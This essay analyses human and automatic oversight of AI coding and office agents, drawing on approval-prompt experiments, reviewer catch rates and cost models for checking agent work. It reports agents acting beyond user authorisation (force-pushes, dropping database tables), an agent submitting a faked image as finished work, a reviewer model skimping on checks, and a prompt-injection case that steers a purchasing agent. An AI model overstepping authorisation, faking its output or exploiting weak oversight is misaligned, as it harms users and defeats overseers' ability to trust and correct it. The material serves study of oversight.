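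Anthropic's account probably describes most users, given how many had already weakened their own checks. The objection still holds for a minority, and Anthropic could easily have protected them. It asked people who had already set a different mode once whether they wanted to switch, and it could have asked everyone else. Some would have clicked through that question too, but careful users could have chosen to keep Manual mode.

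The number of people who have switched back since August would roughly indicate how large this minority is, but the August announcement came too early to include it. Even that number would be too low, because some people who would rather approve actions themselves will stay in auto mode out of inertia.

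## Whether human approval catches harmful actions

Human-in-the-loop designs assume that a person who sees a harmful action before it happens will notice the harm and refuse. To do that, the person has to read the prompt, work out what the action would do, and remember enough about the task to see that it is wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and conclude that effective oversight needs knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. A permission prompt gives the person control and a chance to intervene in time, but the person must already have the knowledge and may have observed very little of what the agent did before the prompt appeared.

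Approval rates can't show whether human reviewers catch harmful actions, because nobody knows how many of the approved actions were harmful. A proper test requires planting actions that the experimenter knows are harmful.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published such a test in August 2026, alongside the new default for Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

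The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, and the remaining cells of this table can be calculated from those figures and the totals.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

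Adding these testers as a second check on the automatic reviewer would have stopped six more commands, raising the catch rate from 89% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it let through, which is where a second check would have been most useful.

The human catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

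The testers were probably less careful than they would have been with their own code, because they would lose nothing by wiping a practice project. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The type of command also matters, because an automatic reviewer with rules against familiar kinds of damage should do well on clearly dangerous commands.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the company's March test, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to plant the command. If the timing was random, the prompts caused the fall from 17% to 5%. But if the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly people who work fast and read little, part of the fall is due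 to differences between testers.

Anthropic commissioned this study and sells the product that performed better. The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that people who must keep clicking "OK" will not behave safely, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, particularly those about hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Even if developers working on their own code were three times as attentive as these testers, though, they would catch about 41% of such commands, less than half of what the reviewer caught.

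### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions, in which users had something to lose. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

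Anthropic found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was still optional, and the people who chose it may have had safer projects or written clearer instructions. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. If it flagged 400 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions out of equal numbers of each, then 6.3% and 2.4% would both amount to about 25 harmful sessions, and the two modes would be equally safe.

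Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that no person saw, because the user's allow-rules had already approved them. That harm would count against manual mode as people use it, but would show little about whether people catch harmful actions when a prompt appears. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, though it supports the same conclusion.

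### Harm that depends on what the user meant

Anthropic had made more modest claims about the same tool in March 2026. It tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer let about nine (17%) through. The company wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Attentive people therefore catch some harmful actions at the approval prompt. The cases can't show how often this happens, because they would not include an action that nobody noticed.

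In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it could take a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission for a force-push. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant. The planted-command experiment hardly measured this advantage, because a clearly dangerous command is a bad idea under almost any reading of the user's request.

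Outside researchers have tested the reviewer on this weakness. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a team from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich built AmPermBench, a set of 128 scenarios about jobs such as deleting old branches and restarting services. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Claude Code took 253 actions across them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a miss rate as high as 81% from this testing and reports that 36.8% of actions fell outside the reviewer's scope.

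The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and the model was older, so 81% is not an estimate of what auto mode misses in ordinary use, but it suggests that the 89% depends heavily on the commands being obviously dangerous. Having users state their limits may be part of the remedy. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reuses the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and finds that automatic checkers do better when users explicitly state what they have authorised.

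### Why people miss harmful actions

Researchers studied people supervising machines for decades before AI agents existed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies that work to agents. One mechanism it describes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A developer who sees an odd command may assume the agent has a reason for it, especially if its last 30 commands were fine. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own.

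Approval fatigue increases with the number of prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability of approving actions one at a time. But fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the failure in Anthropic's experiment, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% after 50 prompts. Some testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their daily work, which taking breaks wouldn't fix.

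People also lose situation awareness, their knowledge of what is happening in a system and what it implies. Suppose a developer answers email while an agent runs 20 steps, then sees a request to delete a folder called "orders_old". Whether the deletion is safe depends on what the agent found in those steps. The developer can spend several minutes reconstructing them or trust the agent and approve in a second. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) paid more or less attention depending on risk, trust and time pressure, and several skipped the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it. One said that following it too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

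People are poor judges of their own attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six Python tasks each and a coding agent with prearranged output. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a silent defect. The researchers told participants that a pass did not guarantee correct code, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

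Participants who found the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks and messages would not have seen this difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that. If the pattern holds more widely, people will review a more reliable agent less carefully because they will see it fail less often.

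The 39% catch rate in this study isn't comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Participants here had minutes to look for bugs in finished code, while Anthropic's testers were answering a prompt in the middle of other work.

### What the person is shown

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, perhaps partly because the two are presented differently. A plan describes the intended result in plain language and usually appears once per task. A permission prompt may show only a line of code, and it looks much like the 40 prompts before it.

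*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they used plans but also set limits in advance, watched the agent work and reviewed the result.

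*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for agents that operate a web browser. In its experiment, 48 participants used agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. The plan-based strategies helped mainly by reducing the number of problematic actions the agents took. Participants under those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible.

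Chen and colleagues conclude from participants' accounts that having the right controls was not enough, because people also had to recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and the researchers argue against simply maximising human involvement.

A better display might help people recognise those moments, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent browses the web. In the first, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and reviewed the results. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent had estimated a youth price it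 couldn't find. Only half of the participants who got an estimated price noticed, and none of them went on to find the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

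In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original display. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new interface and 35 of 48 (73%) with the old one, which is no meaningful improvement. They found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Worryingly, they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old.

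The green ticks are a plausible cause. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting. With only 12 people, the study could also have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, it shows that a display can make reviewers faster and more confident without making them much more accurate.

Reviewers may do better with evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that addresses this by running a command in a sandbox and reporting its effects before anyone approves it. In one case, a user asked the agent to run a database migration, and the command also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto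 mode allowed it because it matched the user's request. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which gave the approver enough evidence to block the command.

The approver in that test was an AI model, but a person would face the same difficulty because the command's text doesn't reveal the dropped tables. The reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record of what the command did, so a person could realistically read one.

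Supervision can also work reasonably well when people know what kind of trouble to expect. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. However, supervising also increased their mental load and narrowed their attention so much that they were less aware of the manipulative designs.

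### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that better displays would not solve. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to step in when something unusual happens, so the operator gets less practice but faces harder cases. As the system improves, the operator practices even less and is least prepared when it fails.

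Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who hands most coding to an agent gradually loses skill at spotting wrong code, and a newcomer may never acquire it. Both then rely on surface signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation or a passed test, which faulty work can easily have.

They add that training could make the problem worse. Companies train models partly on human feedback, and tired users tend to approve whatever is easy to skim. A company that treats those approvals as evidence of good work will train its agents, intentionally or not, to produce confident, simplified summaries, which users will check even less.

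The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for a loss of skill is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own reports and on studies of other uses of AI, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is a very different task from reviewing an agent's commands. A study that followed overseers for a year or more, and measured the share of harmful actions they catch at the start and the end, would provide stronger evidence.

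In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so losing programming skill would probably make people worse overseers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is mild evidence against both a rapid loss of skill and the idea that people learn to supervise agents simply by using them. However, the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

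Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by noting that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, but users do seem to adapt somewhat. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often, which may be a sensible use of limited attention.

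Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but warns that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, as the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study may have done. A further objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them.

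Even a reviewer who keeps all their skills may know less than the agent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes that experts with PhDs score about 65% on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading model scores about 94%. This gap matters most when the reviewer must judge whether the agent's work is correct, and less for many permission prompts. A developer doesn't need to be better than the agent at coding to know that nobody authorised it to touch the customer database.

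Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, two of which change what happens at the moment of decision. The first, which they call "strategic friction", includes having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This directly counters anchoring, but it slows every decision, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. The second, decision design, reserves people's attention for the actions that need it, for example by letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together.

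Training and scheduling are meant to keep reviewers capable and alert. Staff would regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between jobs. The 17% catch rate early in the sessions suggests that breaks alone would not achieve much.

The paper also recommends that employers change the reviewer's role so that the person who approves an action does not benefit from approving it. With coding agents, the developer who answers the approval prompt usually does benefit, because they are waiting for the task to finish. A refund clerk whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed has the same conflict of interest.

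The remaining remedies involve monitoring the reviewers. An employer could track whether they spend less time on each approval while their approval rate stays the same. The paper acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it could wait a few seconds before clicking. Planting known errors is harder to get around. Anthropic's vendor did this once with each tester, and a company could do it regularly with its staff, again changing only the text of the prompt so that approval does no damage. The company would then know how often its reviewers catch errors on its own systems, and could give a break or more training to those who kept missing the planted commands.

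## When it pays to have a person check an agent

A company that knows how often its reviewers catch errors can work out whether their checking is worth what it costs. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, d the catch rate and c the cost of one check. Checking an action prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, so the check pays when

p × d × L > c

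The cost c includes the reviewer's time and any cost of keeping the agent waiting. L is the loss to whoever decides whether to check, so the harm to a customer wrongly denied a refund counts only if the shop bears some of it. The rule also assumes that a caught error costs nothing to fix. If fixing one costs R, then L becomes L − R.

### A month of refunds

Suppose the shop's agent gets 2% of its 10,000 monthly refund requests wrong, and each error costs the shop $120. A clerk who costs $30 an hour can check a request in two minutes, so each check costs $1.

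With no checks, 200 errors cost the shop $24,000 a month. Checking everything adds $10,000 in wages. If the clerk catches 80% of the errors, the other 40 cost $4,800 and the total is $14,800. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, about 173 errors get through and the total is $30,736, so the shop would save nearly $7,000 by not checking. Checking breaks even at a catch rate of 1 ÷ (0.02 × 120), or about 42%.

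An automatic reviewer that costs 2 cents per request and catches 89% would bring the total down to $2,840, before counting false alarms.

| Who checks | Checking | Loss from missed errors | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Clerk, 80% catch rate | $10,000 | $4,800 | $14,800 |
| Clerk, 13.6% catch rate | $10,000 | $20,736 | $30,736 |
| Automatic reviewer, 89% catch rate | $200 | $2,640 | $2,840 |

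The 13.6% and 89% come from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous coding commands. They are only illustrations here, because a wrong refund may be easier or harder to spot than a command that wipes a disk. The 80% is an assumed rate for an attentive clerk.

False alarms would have to be very expensive to change the ranking. If the automatic reviewer wrongly held 0.4% of the correct refunds, the rate in Anthropic's March test, it would hold 39 a month. Paying a clerk to check those and the 178 real errors it stopped would cost another $217. Even at 8.5%, the rate for the fast first stage alone, it would hold 833 correct refunds, and each would have to cost the shop about $25 before the reviewer cost more than it saved.

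A bigger danger is that the clerk who checks the held refunds will release them without much thought. If the clerk releases 86.4% of them this way, only 24 of the 178 real errors stay blocked and the monthly total rises to about $21,500. A clerk who knows that most held refunds are wrong should do better, but the shop gets the $2,840 only if somebody acts on the reviewer's warnings.

The owner can also have only some refunds checked. A clerk who catches 80% of errors is worth $1 per check on any request where an error would cost more than $62.50. For a clerk who catches 13.6%, the threshold is about $368, so even poor checking can pay on the largest refunds. If the agent improved and its error rate fell from 2% to 1%, the 80% clerk would prevent an average of 96 cents of loss per $1 check and would no longer be worth employing to check every refund.

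### A second check for a rare, expensive mistake

Once the automatic reviewer is in place, having a clerk check every refund again costs more than it saves. The remaining errors cost 26 cents per request, so even a clerk who caught every one would cost $10,000 and save $2,640.

The agent also makes a rarer mistake. Once in 100,000 requests, or about every ten months, it refunds a wholesale customer's whole account instead of one order, and the shop loses $50,000. This averages $5,000 a month. If the automatic reviewer catches 89% of these mistakes too, the average loss falls to $550 a month. Checking all 10,000 requests a second time still doesn't pay, because the total remaining loss is only about 32 cents per request.

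But this mistake can happen only on wholesale accounts, which make, say, 100 of the requests. Each of those requests has a remaining expected loss of $5.76, most of it from the rare mistake. A clerk who catches 80% of what the reviewer missed saves $461 a month for $100 of work, and the check would break even if the clerk caught about 17%.

Anthropic's testers caught about that share early in their sessions, but only 5% on the commands that the automatic reviewer had let through. At 5%, the clerk would save $29 at the same cost of $100. The clerk could be well worth having as the only check. Each wholesale request would then carry an expected loss of $52.40, and preventing even 13.6% of that loss would save about $7.

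So a person is worth adding as a second reviewer if they look at different evidence from the first, for example by calling the wholesale customer. It may be cheaper for the owner to cap the refund tool at $5,000, which would prevent most of the loss without any checking.

Average losses understate the case for checking when a single loss could ruin the business. A large retailer can treat a $50,000 loss every ten months as $5,000 a month, but a small shop might close after the first loss. Its owner could sensibly pay for checks that cost slightly more than they save on average, just as people buy insurance.

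### How long to spend on a check

A reviewer also chooses how long to look for errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent. In its main example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to fix it, while an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later.

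The reviewer should keep looking as long as another minute saves more than a minute later. With these numbers, the reviewer should stop once the chance of an undiscovered error falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the agent errs less often than that, the reviewer shouldn't check at all.

If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the best review lasts about nine minutes, and if it is wrong 50% of the time, about twenty. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. A better agent therefore saves reviewing time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until it is good enough to go unchecked. Making errors easier to find improves the finished work, because it lowers the remaining chance of error at which the reviewer should stop. The constant error rate depends on assuming exponential search, and Lijo finds that it drifts under other assumptions.

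Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the reviewer knowing how often the agent is wrong. A reviewer who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes a task but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who is ten times too suspicious loses only about seven minutes. Someone unsure of an agent's error rate should therefore lean towards suspicion.

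Lijo tested part of this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial briefs that another model had drafted. Each brief had nine figures that the reviewer could look up in company filings. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a planted error. The reviewer let no errors through when Lijo told it the true rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up seven fewer figures on average, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the times given in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an expected 135 minutes of later work. Warning it that the 3% rate was unverified made little difference.

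The experiment tested one model and no people, but it is directly relevant to automatic reviewers. A company that puts an agent's track record into the reviewer's instructions needs to measure that record properly first.

Measuring an agent's error rate takes a lot of checking. As a rule of thumb, a company that audits k pieces of work and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ k. The shop's clerk, who catches 80% of errors, costs more than the checking saves once the agent's error rate falls below 1.04%, so the owner would need about 290 clean audits in a row before letting the clerk go. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% would have only about a one-in-four chance of passing that test, so the owner would probably have to audit a larger sample and allow a few errors in it. The audits also need to be much more careful than a two-minute check, because an auditor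 who misses errors will approve almost any agent.

### When errors spread

In the refund example, each error costs the same however many other refunds go unchecked. But agents can also repeat or build on their own mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's catalogue page containing planted instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then orders from that supplier at 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. A weekly review would have stopped it after about ten orders.

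Their model looks for the best share of actions to leave unreviewed. Call that share x. Each review costs c, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action when errors don't spread, which in the earlier notation is p × L. The average cost per action is

c(1 − x) + hx(1 + βx)

The first term is the cost of reviewing. The second is the harm from unreviewed actions, and β sets how much that harm grows as more of the agent's work goes unreviewed. With β at 1.5, the value Darapaneni and colleagues use, an unreviewed action does two and a half times as much harm when nothing is reviewed as it would on its own. The cost is lowest where

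x = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)

provided the answer lies between 0 and 1. If it is negative, the company should review everything, and if it is above 1, nothing.

Suppose the shop's agent also emails customers about deliveries. Reviewing an email costs $1, and leaving it unreviewed causes 30 cents of expected harm. The best share to leave unreviewed is then 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or 78%. Darapaneni and colleagues also give 0.78 for an agent whose harm is "a third" of the review cost. Their figure matches a ratio of 0.30, whereas a ratio of exactly one third gives 0.67.

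At a ratio of one third, leaving 78% of actions unreviewed instead of 67% raises the cost by less than 1%. For the 30-cent emails, the best mix costs about 73 cents per email, and reviewing none costs 75 cents. The choice matters more when actions are more harmful. If the expected harm were 80 cents, the formula would leave only 8% unreviewed, at a cost of 99 cents per action. Full autonomy would cost $2 and reviewing everything would cost $1, so a company that can't estimate the numbers well would lose very little by reviewing too much.

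In Darapaneni and colleagues' equation, reviewing nothing is cheapest once the harm, h, falls below c ÷ (1 + 2β), which is a quarter of the review cost, c, when β is 1.5. They say that full autonomy doesn't pay even when the harm is below the review cost, because the last unreviewed actions are the most expensive, but their equation doesn't quite support this.

A larger problem is that the model has no catch rate, so it assumes every reviewed action is harmless. Under the model, the shop should check every refund even with no spread, because an unreviewed refund costs $2.40 on average and a check costs $1. But if the clerk catches only 13.6% of errors, checking every refund loses money. The model also treats all actions alike, although Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that a company should set autonomy separately for each class of action. A shop does this when it reviews wholesale refunds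 but not delivery emails.

Nobody has measured β for a working agent, as Darapaneni and colleagues note. They suggest logging an agent's actions for a week and recording which were reviewed and which did harm. Until someone does this, the useful lesson is that if errors can spread, a quick check after the tenth purchase may prevent more harm than a careful one at the end of the month.

Errors can also build up when agents pass work to one another. If each agent in a chain loses 3% of what the user wanted, about 14% is lost after five agents and 26% after ten. A person who reviews only the end of a long chain should therefore expect a p much higher than any single agent's error rate.

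Darapaneni and colleagues also propose a ceiling on total spending, borrowed from information security research, where under certain assumptions the best investment never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For the shop's $24,000 in losses, the ceiling would be about $8,900, which rules out a $10,000 clerk. Yet the clerk who catches 80% leaves the shop $9,200 better off than no checking. The ceiling depends on each extra dollar of protection preventing less loss than the one before, but checking the ten-thousandth refund prevents as much loss on average as checking the first.

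### Pricing a whole task

For a larger job, such as designing a brochure, a person often reviews the finished work and redoes it by hand if the agent has failed. Let a be the cost of the agent's attempt, r the cost of reviewing it, s the agent's success rate and H the cost of having a person do the job from the start. The expected cost of trying the agent first is

a + r + (1 − s)H

The company pays for every attempt (a) and review (r), and also pays for the human work (H) when the agent fails. Trying the agent first is cheaper than going straight to a person when the agent's success rate (s) is greater than (a + r) ÷ H. If an attempt costs $20, a review $100 and the human work $600, the agent has to succeed more than 20% of the time.

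*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of s for freelance work. It collects 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the files and the professional's finished work. One example, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different centre stone. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

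The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Success rate | Agent | Expected cost | Compared with $600 |
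|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Best in October 2025 | $705 | $105 more |
| 16.1% | Claude Fable 5 | $623 | $23 more |
| About 21% | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | $594 | $6 less |
| 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 | $472 | $128 less |

On these assumptions, trying an agent first went in about a year from wasting money to saving 21%, even though the best agent still fails on most projects.

The $600 is close to the average cost of the index's projects, $632.60, but the median is only $200, and many small jobs don't justify a $100 review. For a $200 job, the agent would have to succeed 60% of the time to break even. At a 41.3% success rate, trying it first would cost $237. Small jobs should be quicker to review, and if the review cost fell in proportion, to about $33, the total would be $171.

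The $20 figure for the agent's attempt may be too low. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites an average of $26.54 per task for Fable 5.2 on a different set of tests. In the July round of the Remote Labor Index, evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project and the other new models up to $50, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. If each attempt cost the full $150, the total would be $602 even at a 41.3% success rate, wiping out the saving. The cost of an attempt also includes the time a person spends writing the brief, which a busy manager may forget to count.

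An average success rate can mislead a particular employer. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee. An employer who can tell which jobs an agent is likely to finish can get a higher success rate than the average by sending it only those. A job's length may be a poor guide, since 新智元 reports that the projects that took people longest were not reliably the hardest for agents.

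### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI applied the same formula to a wider range of office work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and other experts compared the models' work with a human's without knowing which was which. On 220 of these tasks, a person took an average of 404 minutes, at a cost of $361, while reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86.

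GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, which made it 474 times cheaper than the expert if nobody checked its work. But experts preferred its work to the human's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviewed GPT-5's one attempt at each task and fully redid the failures, the average cost was about $307, or 1.18 times cheaper than the expert alone. Using the older GPT-4o, whose work experts preferred 12.5% of the time, was more expensive than the expert alone because the reviews cost more than the few successes saved.

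Review costs 24% as much as the human's work here, compared with 17% in the freelance example. If reviewing a $600 project also cost 24%, or $143, trying an agent with a 21% success rate would cost $637 and no longer save money. Trying Fable 5.2 would cost $515, which would still save money.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider asking the model to try again until its work is good enough. For GPT-5, this raises the saving to 1.63 times. They assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which they think is pessimistic because people improve their instructions after a failure. However, the model may be unable to do some tasks at all. If Fable 5.2 could do 41.3% of the freelance projects every time and the rest never, a second try would raise the expected cost from $472 to $543.

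The assumption that people redo failed work from scratch is also pessimistic. Lijo recalculates GPT-5's speedup with the time to fix a failure ranging from a full redo down to zero, and gets 1.12 to 3.56 times. Even the top figure is far below the 90 times that comes from timing the model alone. Reviewing takes 27% as long as a person would take to do the work, so a better model can't raise the speedup above about 3.7 times unless the reviews get shorter.

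### Failures the reviewer doesn't recognise

All of these whole-task figures, including the $472 for Fable 5.2, assume that the reviewer recognises every failure, as Lijo points out about GDPval. Failures are also easier to recognise in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index than at work, because evaluators can compare the agent's output with a professional's finished version, which a manager who needed the agent wouldn't have. Even with that version, GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, although evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94% of the time.

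To allow for missed failures, let d be the share of failed work that the reviewer catches and L the loss when failed work goes out. The expected cost becomes

a + r + (1 − s)(dH + (1 − d)L)

Suppose the reviewer catches 39% of failures, the share of hidden bugs that programmers fixed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. With a 41.3% success rate, the company would spend about $257 per project on the agent, the reviews and the redone work. That is well below $472, but only because the reviewer misses so many failures. If each missed failure costs more than about $957, hiring a person from the start would be cheaper. At $2,000 in refunds and lost clients for each missed failure, the average cost rises to about $974 per project.

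Some failures are hard to see without specialist tools. In one project on the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D model, and evaluators could detect this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. 新智元 reports that AI graders put GPT-5.5's success rate on such work at nearly three times the real rate of 6.3%. This means that nearly two thirds of the work they accepted must have been failures. An automatic reviewer that blocks dangerous commands well may therefore be a poor replacement for the $100 review of a finished project.

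As Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, GDPval's cost estimate also leaves out catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is nearly 2% of all tasks. If reviewers missed half of these mistakes and each missed one cost about $5,900, the losses would cancel the $54 saving per task.

People do miss enough failures for this to matter. Lijo uses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Those without AI took 38 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26 minutes, and 60% were right. Lijo calculates that using the model saved time overall only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole task took without it.

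## The case for augmentation

The cost comparisons so far treat the person as a check on the agent. Supporters of augmentation want the person to contribute more than that, with agents that help people do harder or newer work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is valuable well before it is reliable enough to work alone.
2. A person working with AI can do better than either could alone.
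3. Designs that need human expertise keep it valuable, which spreads the gains from AI more widely.
4. Companies should therefore build agents to work with people.

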